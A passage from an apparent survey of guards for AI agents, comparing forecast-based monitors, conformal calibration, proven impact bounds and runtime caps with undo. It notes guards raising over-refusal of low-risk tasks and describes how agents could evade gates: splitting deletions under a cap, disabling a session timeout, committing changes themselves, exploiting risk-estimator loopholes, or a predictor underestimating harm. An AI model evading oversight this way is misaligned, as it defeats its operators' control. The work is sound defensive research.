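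For live use, the paper reports weighted scores on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. One score gives 80% weight to the share of high-risk tasks completed and 20% to the share of low-risk tasks refused. With an agent based on Qwen3-VL, SeerGuard lowered this score from 0.347 to 0.135. The paper's scores at several weightings imply that the agent completed about 43% of high-risk tasks without SeerGuard and 13% with it, while its refusals of low-risk tasks rose from about zero to 17%. With agents based on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeerGuard also cut completed high-risk tasks to between 13% and 16%, but the agents refused 22% and 26% of low-risk tasks.

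Xiong and colleagues trained a guard called Vanguard to make forecasts from unfinished runs. They simulated complete runs and cut them off at important decisions. Vanguard first summarizes what it expects to happen next, then uses the summary to judge whether the run is safe. During training, they rewarded each summary both for matching what actually followed and for leading to the right judgment.

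Across four benchmarks, attacks and other unsafe outcomes occurred in an average of 39.7% of cases without a guard, 23.0% with six other defenses and 7.1% with Vanguard. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions, the agent completed 68% of the harmless tasks with or without Vanguard. The paper gives no miss rates, but dividing the rate of unsafe outcomes with Vanguard by the rate without a guard gives a rough estimate. By this measure, Vanguard missed about 9% of the harm on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans, and 33% on AgentDojo.

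These experiments are also the most direct evidence that forecasts help. On three of the benchmarks, attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time when Vanguard wrote forecasts and 12.3% when it judged without them. With a summary of what actually happened next, the rate was 5.2%, so the imperfect forecasts gave about 70% of the benefit of perfect ones. This comparison may exaggerate how much forecasts help, because Vanguard had learned to rely on them, but a version trained without forecasting did even worse, at 14.9%. Attacks were much harder to catch early. When the guard saw only the first quarter of each run, 28.0% of attacks succeeded, and on LPS-Bench nearly half did.

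Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. Their results imply that it missed 3.7% of unsafe runs on that benchmark, and it raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. Each percentage is consistent with one error in 27 runs, which would be too small a sample to establish a low miss rate. On three other benchmarks, DreamGuard missed between 23% and 26% of unsafe runs. An intervention at any point in a run counts as a catch, so DreamGuard may have prevented less harm than these figures suggest.

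Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on the same four benchmarks, where it missed between 62% and 85% of unsafe runs. Its developers reported 97.6% compliance on WASP, partly because compliance includes agents that would have behaved well anyway. SafePred was probably also at a disadvantage in the comparison, which left out its replanning, and its developers built it for graphical interfaces. In independent tests, Zhao and colleagues found that giving predictions more influence did not consistently make agents safer.

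### A threshold on the chance of staying safe

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, first called Pro2Guard, that sets the threshold on a probability. An expert describes the environment with a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, 184 transitions began in the state where the agent was in the kitchen and the stove was off. The agent turned the stove on in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

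ProbGuard uses these transition probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, such as being away too long with the stove on. It intervenes if this chance is below the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.9 and the calculated chance is 0.86, it warns the agent, which can then turn off the stove before leaving. ProbGuard can also stop the agent. Wang and colleagues measured the following results in simulated household tasks.

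| Threshold and response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.3, stop | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5, stop | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.7, stop | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.9, stop | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| 0.9, warn | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting removed about 94% of the unsafe runs but also more than 80% of the completed tasks. In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but in one scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation. At 0.7, six of the seven warnings came more than 13 seconds ahead, but it also raised a false alarm on every safe run.

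Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs. They calculate that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated chance of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. Even a margin of 0.1 would be much too coarse for rare disasters, because a 5% chance of disaster and a 1 in 10,000 chance could produce the same estimate.

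### Replacing the dangerous action

When the agent is already in a dangerous situation, stopping it can cause harm. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of a car heading for an obstacle at high speed. Their guard, ReGuard, follows an approach from control engineering and replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. It uses a margin, which measures the distance from failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. ReGuard estimates a value for each proposed action:

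value = min(margin after the action, best value attainable from there).

ReGuard estimates a value for each action, which is roughly the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if the agent takes that action and the guard then keeps the car as safe as it can. If the value is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest value. It learns these values in a simulator from the outcomes of its actions.

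In simulated driving, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the best baseline that also saw only a text description of the scene. A guard with access to the simulator's true state reached it safely in 85.2%. In a shopping test, the guard could remove up to five items to bring a cart under a $50 budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model ReGuard is based on succeeded with five.

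Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a good recovery method barely helped, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late for any recovery. This supports the case for looking several steps ahead. But ReGuard's forecasts were often too optimistic. It recognized only 56% of the actions from which its recovery method would fail. The approach also needs a simulator that reliably shows what counts as harm, and Pandya and colleagues note that many kinds of agent don't have one.

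### Choosing a threshold from known cases

Supporters of this position address all these errors through calibration, which means measuring how often the forecasts are wrong and setting the threshold accordingly. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the actions it gives a 10% chance of harm turn out to be harmful. The threshold is then the highest probability of harm that will be tolerated. But SafePred's score measures severity, not probability, so a threshold of 0.5 doesn't by itself specify how much risk is tolerated.

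Conformal methods work with any score. They set the threshold using cases that were held out of training and whose outcomes the developer knows. DreamGuard uses safe runs as these cases to limit false alarms. Limiting missed harmful actions requires harmful cases, and the method for doing so is conformal risk control, which *CORA* (2026) credits to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024).

Suppose a developer has 199 harmful actions and wants the gate to miss at most 5% of new ones. The gate blocks an action if its risk score exceeds the threshold. Conformal risk control picks the highest threshold for which

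(misses among the held-out cases + 1) / (199 + 1) ≤ 0.05.

To keep the chance of missing a harmful action to 5%, a developer with scores for 199 harmful actions can allow nine misses. The developer sorts the scores and sets the threshold just below the tenth lowest, say 0.31. To be cautious, the calculation counts the next harmful action as a tenth miss. The method works because that action's score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. The gate misses the action only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10 in 200, or 5%.

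For a target of 1 in 10,000, the same formula requires at least 9,999 harmful cases, and the gate must catch every one. That is a third of the 30,000 cases needed to show such a miss rate with 95% confidence, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over the sets of held-out cases the developer might have collected. For example, with 199 cases and a 5% target, about one threshold in 20 would have a true miss rate above 7.7%.

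### What the guarantee leaves open

The old and new cases also have to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A new version of the agent or an attacker who studies the gate can break this condition. An agent that rewrites blocked actions also breaks it, because the gate's decisions then influence which actions the gate receives. DreamGuard's false alarms rose from 3.7% of safe runs on SafetyDrift, where its threshold was calibrated, to 29.4% in a new setting, AgentDojo.

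Other methods adjust the threshold as results come in. According to Khosravi (2026), these limit only the long-run average error, so a gate could make many errors in one month and still meet the limit by making few over the next year. *Conformal Selective Acting* proposes continually testing each candidate threshold and using the highest one that currently passes, so that the limit holds at every moment in a particular deployment. The method is for models whose answers software can check, and it would be hard to apply to harm that surfaces months later.

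Which rate the developer controls also matters. *Taming Variability* (2025) uses conformal risk control to calibrate a gate that can release a language model's output, withhold it, request a new one or escalate the case. *CORA* applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phones, and limits the share of executed actions that are harmful to a level the user sets. This share differs from the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the gate lets through. If 1 in 200 proposed actions is harmful, a gate that blocks nothing meets a 1% limit even though its miss rate is 100%.

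A gate can also meet its average target while missing every harmful action of one type. Suppose 4% of harmful actions use scripts that the estimator can't interpret, and the gate misses all of them. If it misses about 1% of the rest, it still meets a 5% target. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) proposes a version of conformal risk control for tool calls that is stratified by role, and *G-CARB* (2026) proposes a conformal risk budget for harm that arises from a combination of steps. But at a 5% target, a separate guarantee for each group requires at least 19 harmful cases from that group, and someone has to know in advance which groups to distinguish.

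Finally, the calculation counts every miss equally, whether the action deletes 10,000 records or a million. The developer could count lost records instead, but the formula then adds the largest possible loss in place of the 1. With a table of a million records and 199 held-out cases, the developer could guarantee only that the average loss per harmful action is at most 1,000,000 / 200, or 5,000 records, even if the gate caught every held-out case. Reducing this limit to 10 records would take about 100,000 harmful cases without a miss.

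## The case for gating only on proven upper bounds

Calibration leaves some misses, and nobody knows in advance how large they will be. A gate that uses sound upper bounds has no misses. Such a bound is never below the true harm, so no action the gate allows can do more harm than the threshold permits. Estimation error can only cause false blocks.

A proven upper bound needs no safety margin, because the true number can't exceed it. In the customer database, where the gate must stop any deletion of 10,000 or more records, it can allow any script with a bound of 9,999 or less. If the gate can't interpret a script, the only safe bound is the size of the whole table, so the gate blocks the script.

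Retries and selection also don't weaken a proven bound. An agent can submit 20 versions of a deletion, or draft a thousand and pick the one with the lowest bound, but each version's true harm is still at or below its bound. The owner doesn't need 30,000 harmful test cases either, because the guarantee comes from a proof, but has to check the proof's assumptions instead.

The guarantee covers one action at a time, so an agent could still empty a table of 50,000 records with six deletions of up to 9,000 each. But sound bounds can be added up, so if the gate keeps a running total of the bounds for all the deletions it has allowed, the number of records actually deleted can't exceed that total.

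A gate that blocks every action also lets no harmful ones through. Ray (2026) makes this point in *What Can Be Enforced?* about conformal calibration, where blocking every action may be the only way to meet the target. The case for gating on proven bounds therefore depends on how tight the bounds are.

### Run, block or refer

Some methods also prove a lower bound, a figure that is never above the true harm. With both bounds, a gate can follow a three-way rule:

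- run the action if the upper bound is at or below the threshold,
- block it if the lower bound is above the threshold, and
- otherwise refer it to a person or a stricter check.

In a table of 50,000 customers, with a threshold of 9,999 deletions, a command that deletes the customer with a particular ID has an upper bound of 1, so it runs. A command that deletes every row has a lower bound of 50,000, so the gate blocks it. For a command that deletes all accounts inactive for a year, the stored statistics might prove only that the number is between 200 and 14,000, so the gate refers it to the stricter check. That check could be a query that counts the matching rows, which gives the exact number of deletions if nobody changes the table first.

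Under this rule, the gate's own decisions to run or block are always right, and it refers every uncertain action to a person. The owner can count these referrals but can't count misses. A person can examine every referral if the gate refers one action in 1,000, but if it refers a third of all actions, reviewers will probably start approving them without much thought. The proof doesn't cover the actions they approve.

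Lower bounds can also correct a statistical estimate. If the estimator predicts 800 deleted rows but the lower bound is 12,000, the estimate must be wrong. *How Out-of-Bounds Are Your Cardinality Estimates?* (Stoian, Bang and colleagues, 2026) checks database systems' estimates this way and calls them safe only if they lie between the lower and upper bounds. On one benchmark, moving unsafe estimates to the nearest bound reduced the median q-error of Microsoft's Fabric data warehouse from 16.8 to 8.8.

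### How engineers bound a program's running time

Static worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis derives an upper bound on a program's running time without running it. Gustafsson and Ermedahl's *Experiences from Applying WCET Analysis in Industrial Settings* divides the analysis into three phases: finding which paths the program can take, finding how long each piece of code can take, and combining the two.

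A toy program reads up to ten sensor values. If a value is out of range, the program corrects it, which is slow. Otherwise it just stores the value. At the end it sends a report.

The analysis splits the compiled program into basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions with no branches inside them. It then draws a control-flow graph, with an arrow from each block to every block that can follow it. The toy program has six blocks.

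| Block | Longest time (processor cycles) | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 5 | Test |
| Test (are any values left?) | 2 | Check or Report |
| Check (is the value in range?) | 3 | Correct or Store |
| Correct | 20 | Test |
| Store | 4 | Test |
| Report | 6 | End |

The times in the middle column are hard to determine, and Wilhelm and colleagues list caches, pipelines and branch prediction among the reasons. A cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data. The Correct block might take 20 cycles if its table of corrections is in the cache and 50 if the processor has to fetch it from main memory. Which case applies depends on everything the program did before, and there are far too many possible histories to test them all.

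The usual solution is abstract interpretation, which steps through the program while keeping a description that covers every state the processor could be in at each point. For the cache, the description can be a list of the data that is certainly there. Where two paths meet, the analysis keeps only the items on both lists. If Setup loads the correction table and nothing in the loop can push it out, the table is on the list whenever the program reaches Correct, and 20 cycles is a safe figure. If the analysis can't prove this, it has to assume 50.

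The analysis treats the pipeline similarly. A processor starts on one instruction before it has finished the previous ones, so the time an instruction takes depends on the instructions around it. The analysis tracks every pipeline state that could occur at the start of a block and uses the longest time that any of them leads to.

The last phase finds the costliest path. The toy program has 2,047 possible paths, since each of up to ten values can go either way. With 100 values there would be more than 10^30. Li and Malik, in *Performance Analysis of Embedded Software Using Implicit Path Enumeration*, note that the number of paths typically grows exponentially with the size of the program, so listing them soon becomes impossible. Implicit path enumeration considers only how many times each block runs and ignores the order. For the toy program, it chooses these counts to maximize

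5 × Setup + 2 × Test + 3 × Check + 20 × Correct + 4 × Store + 6 × Report

under the following constraints:

- Setup = 1 and Report = 1
- Test = Setup + Correct + Store (the three blocks that lead to Test)
- Test = Check + Report (the two blocks that can follow it)
- Check = Correct + Store
- Check ≤ 10 (the loop bound)

This is an integer linear program, which standard software can solve. In the solution, Test runs 11 times, Check and Correct run 10 times each, and Store never runs. The bound is 5 + 22 + 30 + 200 + 0 + 6 = 263 cycles. If the analysis had failed to prove that the correction table stays in the cache, the bound would be 563.

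Engineers can tighten the bound by adding facts about the program. If they know that at most three sensors can give values out of range, they add Correct ≤ 3, and the bound falls to 151 cycles. But if they are wrong and five values are out of range, the program can take 183. The proof holds only if such an annotation is true, so a mistake in it can cause a miss.

### Why some programs have no bound

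Without the constraint Check ≤ 10, the toy problem has no maximum, because the loop could repeat forever. A sound tool then has to report that it has found no bound. AbsInt, which sells the WCET tool aiT, reproduces a University of Stuttgart comparison in which aiT gave an infinite time for three test programs that apparently never end.

Some loop bounds are obvious from the code, but others depend on data, and no method can find them all. Suppose a method gave a correct, finite time bound for every program that eventually stops. We could then find out whether any given program stops by running it for that long. If it was still running afterwards, it would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. Every sound method must therefore fail to bound some programs that do stop.

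Developers of safety-critical software can accept this because they write their programs to be analyzable. An AI agent with shell access can propose any program. A gate based on proofs would have to block many of these programs, or the developer would have to limit the agent to actions the gate can analyze, such as database commands of a fixed form. The rules a gate enforces can also be hard to analyze. Ray proves that if a safety policy uses two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can always decide whether the policy is trivial.

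Even for small, carefully written programs, the analysis can take a lot of manual work. In *Experiences from Industrial WCET Analysis Case Studies*, Ermedahl, Gustafsson and Lisper describe a project that used aiT on four system calls of an operating system for devices such as mobile phones and aircraft. The routines had 78 to 143 instructions and needed 10 to 33 annotations each. Many loops depended on data structures that change while the system runs, so finding their bounds required a deep understanding of the code and help from its designers.

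The analysts also assumed typical settings, because a single bound for all settings would have been far too high to be useful. They left out error-handling code, so their bounds don't cover runs in which an error occurs.

Ermedahl and colleagues suggest formulas with parameters as a remedy. For the toy program with n values, the bound is 13 + 25n cycles, or 263 for ten values and only 63 for two. This approach seems promising for AI agents too, because a tool's developer could derive a formula once and the gate would fill in the parameters of each call.

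### How tight the bounds are

Several groups have compared aiT's bounds with measured or simulated times. AbsInt quotes Airbus as saying that the bound was typically about 25% higher than the measured time for the same task. The true worst case lies between the two, so the bound exceeded it by less than that. Airbus tested an early prototype in 2003.

Academic studies are a better source than a vendor's page, but they don't all test the same thing. Gustafsson and Ermedahl report one in which aiT's figures were on average about 5% above those of a processor simulator, and none was below. But each test program had only one path, and the researchers gave aiT the exact number of times each block ran. The 5% therefore includes error from the processor model but not from loop bounds or impossible paths.

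In *Static WCET Analysis of Task-Oriented Code for Construction Vehicles*, Sehlberg (2005) used a more demanding method on 13 tasks from the transmission computer of Volvo's articulated haulers. Sehlberg excluded the impossible paths that aiT had selected, found the inputs that would lead to the worst remaining path, and ran the task with those inputs on an emulator. According to AbsInt, the proven bounds were on average 16% above the measured times. The figures Volvo had been using, which came from tests plus a large margin and carried no guarantee, were 212% above.

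AbsInt also lists an overestimate of 7–8% in a 2006 contest between WCET tools and 23% in a 2017 university study. In a 2018 study of four programs, the overestimate was between 4% and 15%, although a less precise setting averaged 28%. A vendor may prefer to list favorable results, but these studies are good evidence that bounds within about 30% are achievable on simple processors. Processors with several cores are much harder to analyze.

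If a gate's bounds were never more than 25% too high, the gate would wrongly block only actions whose true impact was above 80% of the threshold. A statistical gate whose predictions are typically off by a factor of 3 needs a safety margin of a factor of 72 to achieve a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Bounds on the size of a query result

Database researchers have developed sound bounds for joins. Suppose one table lists orders and another lists support tickets. Ann has two orders and two tickets, Ben has one order and three tickets, and Cleo has one of each. A join that pairs every order with every ticket from the same customer produces 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 8 rows.

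Now suppose the optimizer has only each table's degree sequence, the sorted list of how often each customer appears, but not which customer has which count. The sequences are 2, 1, 1 for orders and 3, 2, 1 for tickets. The join is largest if the customer with the most orders also has the most tickets, and so on down the lists, which gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9 rows. It is smallest if one list is reversed, which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7 rows, so the true size must lie between 7 and 9. Stoian and colleagues use the same numbers to explain both bounds.

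The traditional estimate multiplies the sizes of the two tables and divides by the number of different customers, which gives 4 × 6 / 3 = 8. That happens to be the true size, but the formula would also give 8 if the true size were 7 or 9, and nothing in the result shows when it is far off.

The lower bound of 7 assumes that every customer appears in both tables. If the tables might have no customers in common, the lower bound is 0. *The Case for Cardinality Lower Bounds* (Stoian, Camacho-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) therefore first proves a minimum number of shared values. Its method, xBound, works only for joins in which all the tables share a single key.

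Real degree sequences can have millions of entries. Replacing them with simpler step functions that are never lower still gives an upper bound, but a looser one. In an example from *SafeBound* (Deeds, Suciu and Balazinska, 2022), a column with 11 rows looks as if it had 15 when the function has two steps and 24 when it has one. SafeBound instead simplifies the running total of the counts, which leaves the size of the table unchanged. It also stores separate sequences for common values, so that a condition such as "country = France" lowers the bound. With SafeBound's bounds, PostgreSQL took up to 80% less time on a set of queries, mainly because it avoided bad plans for the long-running ones.

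Zhang, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *LpBound*, store only a few summary numbers for each sequence, called norms. To get the p-norm, we raise each count to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. The 1-norm is the number of rows, and as p grows, the norm approaches the largest count. For the join of orders and tickets, these numbers give four upper bounds:

- rows in both tables multiplied: 4 × 6 = 24
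- orders times the largest ticket count: 4 × 3 = 12
- tickets times the largest order count: 6 × 2 = 12
- the two 2-norms multiplied: √6 × √14 ≈ 9.2

LpBound uses the smallest bound, so the join has at most 9 rows. Larger queries have too many such formulas to list, so LpBound finds the best one with a linear program, much as WCET analysis finds the slowest path. Zhang and colleagues prove that, up to a small constant, some database with the same statistics produces a result as large as the bound. A much tighter bound would therefore need more information about the data.

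A gate could also use degree sequences to limit how many rows a deletion can remove when it spreads to linked tables. Suppose an agent wants to delete two customers, and the database will also delete their orders and tickets. If the two highest order counts for any customers are 2 and 1, and the two highest ticket counts are 3 and 2, then deleting any two customers removes at most 2 customers, 3 orders and 5 tickets, or 10 rows. This limit holds only if the statistics are up to date, and bounds of this kind can become very loose in queries that combine many tables.

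### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend this approach to AI systems in general. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in very capable systems, because testers may overlook serious failures and conditions change after deployment. In their proposal, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

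WCET analysis fits this pattern because it has a model of the processor, a deadline and a tool such as aiT. AI agents are harder to analyze this way because the world model may have to include people, companies and other software. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters for safety and, if feasible, to err on the side of caution.

They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect is at level 1, and SafePred's language model seems to belong there. Level 3 requires a full audit of the model by human experts, and level 4 requires a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

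The guarantee can also vary in strictness, from a proof that the system never breaks the specification, to a sound upper bound on the probability that it will, to an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing power increases. The estimate doesn't meet this section's standard because it may be too low when the gate uses it.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This is correct, but this lower bound drops quickly as the number of steps grows. With ε at 1 in 1,000, it is only 37% after 1,000 steps.

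They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems plausible for deliberate takeovers but much less so for accidents, since an agent can delete the wrong database without understanding anything about the consequences. Their last and most convincing reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

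### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound that works when nobody knows the correct world model. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. The most pessimistic member's estimate of an action's risk is always at least as high as the correct member's, whereas a majority vote could be wrong.

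In this method, the committee is a list of theories, each with a probability that reflects prior beliefs and the data so far. To exclude very improbable theories, the gate keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. The gate then rejects an action if any remaining theory gives it a probability of harm above a limit C.

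Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the chance that an action does harm is 0.1%, 2% and 60% under them, respectively. Let C be 5%. If α is 0.1, the gate drops the third theory, the highest remaining chance of harm is 2%, which is below C, and the action runs. If α is 0.04, the third theory stays and the gate rejects the action. A gate that used the weighted average of all three would get 3.6% and let the action run.

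The main result is that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the remaining theories. This holds for every action at every time, even if the data aren't independent. The proof relies on misleading data being rare: the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, the gate keeps the true theory.

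The result has demanding assumptions. The true theory must be on the list, and the gate must calculate the probabilities exactly. Someone also has to choose α without knowing the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is 1 in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 1 in 100 million, so the gate can block an action because of even an extremely improbable theory.

The bound also covers only the probability of harm, not its severity. Small risks add up over many actions, so C would have to be tiny to prevent disasters.

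One test of the rule used a simple game. On each turn, an agent picks one of ten options, and the game ends in an explosion if the reward is too high. The agent considers 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so the guarantee is informative only if α is below about 0.001. With α close to zero, the gate rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but collected little reward. With α close to 1, it often caused explosions. At values in between, the gate did about as well as one that used the weighted average.

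In the experiment, at large values of α, the gate's figure was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was due to the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of harm, the figure was usually too low, which is especially relevant to rare disasters.

Bengio and colleagues list open problems, including how to calculate the probabilities efficiently and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites their result and proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to AI agents.

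*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the Scientist AI proposal further. It describes a model that predicts consequences but has no stake in them, and a gate that withholds an output if acting raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with doing nothing. For example, raising the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the odds by about ten, which adds about 2.3 to their natural logarithm.

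The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this gate. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training rewards that. The theorem addresses deception more than error. It doesn't cover honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, and it measures harm by what the available data suggest, not by what is true. The gate also appears to use a single predicted probability instead of the most pessimistic plausible theory, so the 2024 bound doesn't apply to it directly.

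In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty indicates that an action is risky, which resembles the referral step of the three-way rule. The paper proves that the agent's own policy won't cause any given event of a sufficiently simple kind before a mentor has caused it. The proof is for an idealized agent, and the paper leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

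## The case for limiting actions while they run

Using forecasts or proofs to block harmful actions requires determining what an action will do before it starts. Supporters of runtime limits would instead let the action run, measure its effects as they happen, stop it at a cap and undo what it has done so far. A bad forecast would then waste time or money, but the action would still stop at the cap.

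### One Ethereum transaction

Ethereum's gas limit is the clearest working example. *Gas and fees* describes a transaction that runs a small program to store the number 42 on the blockchain. Suppose the sender sets a limit of 50,000 gas. The network charges gas for each step the program runs.

| Step | Gas charged | Gas left |
|---|---|---|
| Base charge for any transaction | 21,000 | 29,000 |
| Five small instructions that prepare the number | 18 | 28,982 |
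| Write the number to a new storage slot | 22,100 | 6,882 |
| Stop | 0 | 6,882 |

The sender pays for 43,118 gas and gets the other 6,882 back.

If the sender had set the limit at 40,000, only 18,982 gas would have been left for the write, which needs 22,100. The program would have failed there, and the network would have reverted its changes but still charged the sender for all 40,000 gas. At 12 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency) per unit of gas, the failure would have cost 480,000 gwei, and a second attempt with a sufficient limit about 517,000. An estimate 7% too low would therefore have nearly doubled the bill but done no other damage. A much lower estimate, below 21,000, would have added nothing to the bill, because the network rejects such a limit before it runs anything.

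The cap also works on programs that nobody can analyze. With a gas limit of 50,000, an endless loop uses up the 29,000 gas left after the base charge and then fails.

Ethereum can do this because the network calculates how much gas each instruction needs before executing it, so it can stop before exceeding the cap. The program's changes also stay provisional until it finishes. An AI agent's actions often have neither property.

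A gas limit caps gas exactly, but gas only approximates the work that the network's computers do, which is what the limit is meant to control. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026), the network last adjusted the prices for reading and writing stored data in 2021, and the amount of stored data has grown significantly since. The planned Glamsterdam upgrade raises those prices to match the real work. When the Foundation replayed past transactions at the new prices, most were unaffected, but some ran out of gas at their old limits and a few failed even with much higher ones.

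### Databases offer both kinds of limit

SAP's Adaptive Server Enterprise, a database system that Sybase developed, lets administrators choose when a limit applies. According to Sybase's *Choosing a Limit Type*, a limit on input/output (I/O) cost, which reflects how much data a query reads, can apply before or during execution. Limits on the number of rows returned and on elapsed time apply only during execution. The reason is fairly clear for elapsed time, which also depends on how busy the server is and whether the query has to wait for a lock.

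SAP's command reference gives examples in which an administrator aborts a user's transaction if a query's estimated I/O cost exceeds 650, or if a query has returned more than 5,000 rows. For I/O cost, the default is to check the estimate before the query runs and the actual cost later, and to act if either exceeds the limit. This seems sensible, because the advance check can stop a query before it wastes work, while the runtime check catches queries whose I/O cost the optimizer underestimated. Sybase notes that runtime limits may take more processor time and I/O than advance ones. Its advance limits also exclude statements inside triggers, which are code that runs automatically when a table changes.

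PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* describes two simpler caps. A statement timeout aborts any statement that runs longer than a set time, and a transaction timeout ends the whole session if a transaction runs too long. Both are off by default. Any session can change its own statement timeout, so an agent that can run arbitrary commands could switch it off.

Caps can also fail. In a support note for version 15.7 of its database, SAP shows a query that ran to completion at an I/O cost of 1,288,216 despite a limit of 500,000. Such a fault is much easier to find than a case that a forecast misses, because a tester only has to run a query that exceeds the limit and see whether it stops.

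### The meter has to measure the harm

The owner of the customer database wants to stop any deletion of 10,000 or more records. A timeout would do little, because deleting all 50,000 rows of the table may take less than a second. The owner needs to count the deleted rows instead, and can do so in a database transaction, which groups changes so that they either all become permanent ("commit") or all disappear ("roll back"). The gate can start a transaction, run the deletion, read the number of deleted rows and commit only if it is below 10,000.

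Because this count is exact, the gate needs no safety margin and retries don't help the agent, just as with a proven bound. If the database also deletes linked rows in other tables, the gate has to count those as well. The main drawback is that other users may have to wait for the affected rows until the gate allows or blocks the change. Only the gate must be able to commit the change, since an agent that could commit it would bypass the check.

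Without rollback, a runtime cap is much weaker. If the system reads the meter only between steps, the total harm can reach

cap + harm of the largest single step.

Suppose an agent may email at most 100 people, and the system counts recipients after each call. The agent emails 99 individuals and then a mailing list with 50,000 subscribers. The cap stops the agent, but 50,099 people have already received an email. To prevent this, the system has to know the number of recipients before each call and compare it with the remaining allowance, as Ethereum does with gas. This check is again a predicted-impact gate, applied to a single step. It works well for emails if the system can look up the size of the list, but poorly for a script whose effects nobody knows until it runs.

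### Undo for agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to extend undo to AI agents. They argue that people often find it easier to check an action's result than to check the code beforehand, so their system lets the agent act, shows the user the outcome and offers to undo the action.

GoEX can undo a database action in two ways. It can hold the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back, which guarantees a correct undo but makes other users wait. Or it can have a language model write a second command meant to reverse the first. Nobody has to wait, but the reversal may be wrong, so GoEX first tries both commands on a small imitation of the database. This test can miss problems that depend on the real data. For example, a command that sets every customer's discount to zero is easy to reverse if all the test customers had the same discount,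 but not if the real customers had different discounts and nobody saved them.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that many actions can't be undone. For these, they fall back on restricting the agent's access in advance, which they call damage confinement. A user might let the agent read emails but not send them, or give it credentials for the messaging service Slack but not for a bank. This limit is crude, but it doesn't require predicting what the agent will do.

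Undo is still rare in research on long-running agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and fewer still covered undoing outside effects, such as payments. Several newer systems offer undo. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two others. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans a task, and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions that an "undo agent" can revert, and uses a severity score to decide whether to commit.

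### How Cordon checks effects before they become permanent

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a transaction to an agent's whole task. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note on how to fix the problem and prepares a Slack message for the team. Every step is reasonable, but the message could disclose the key.

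Cordon intercepts each tool call and handles it in three phases.

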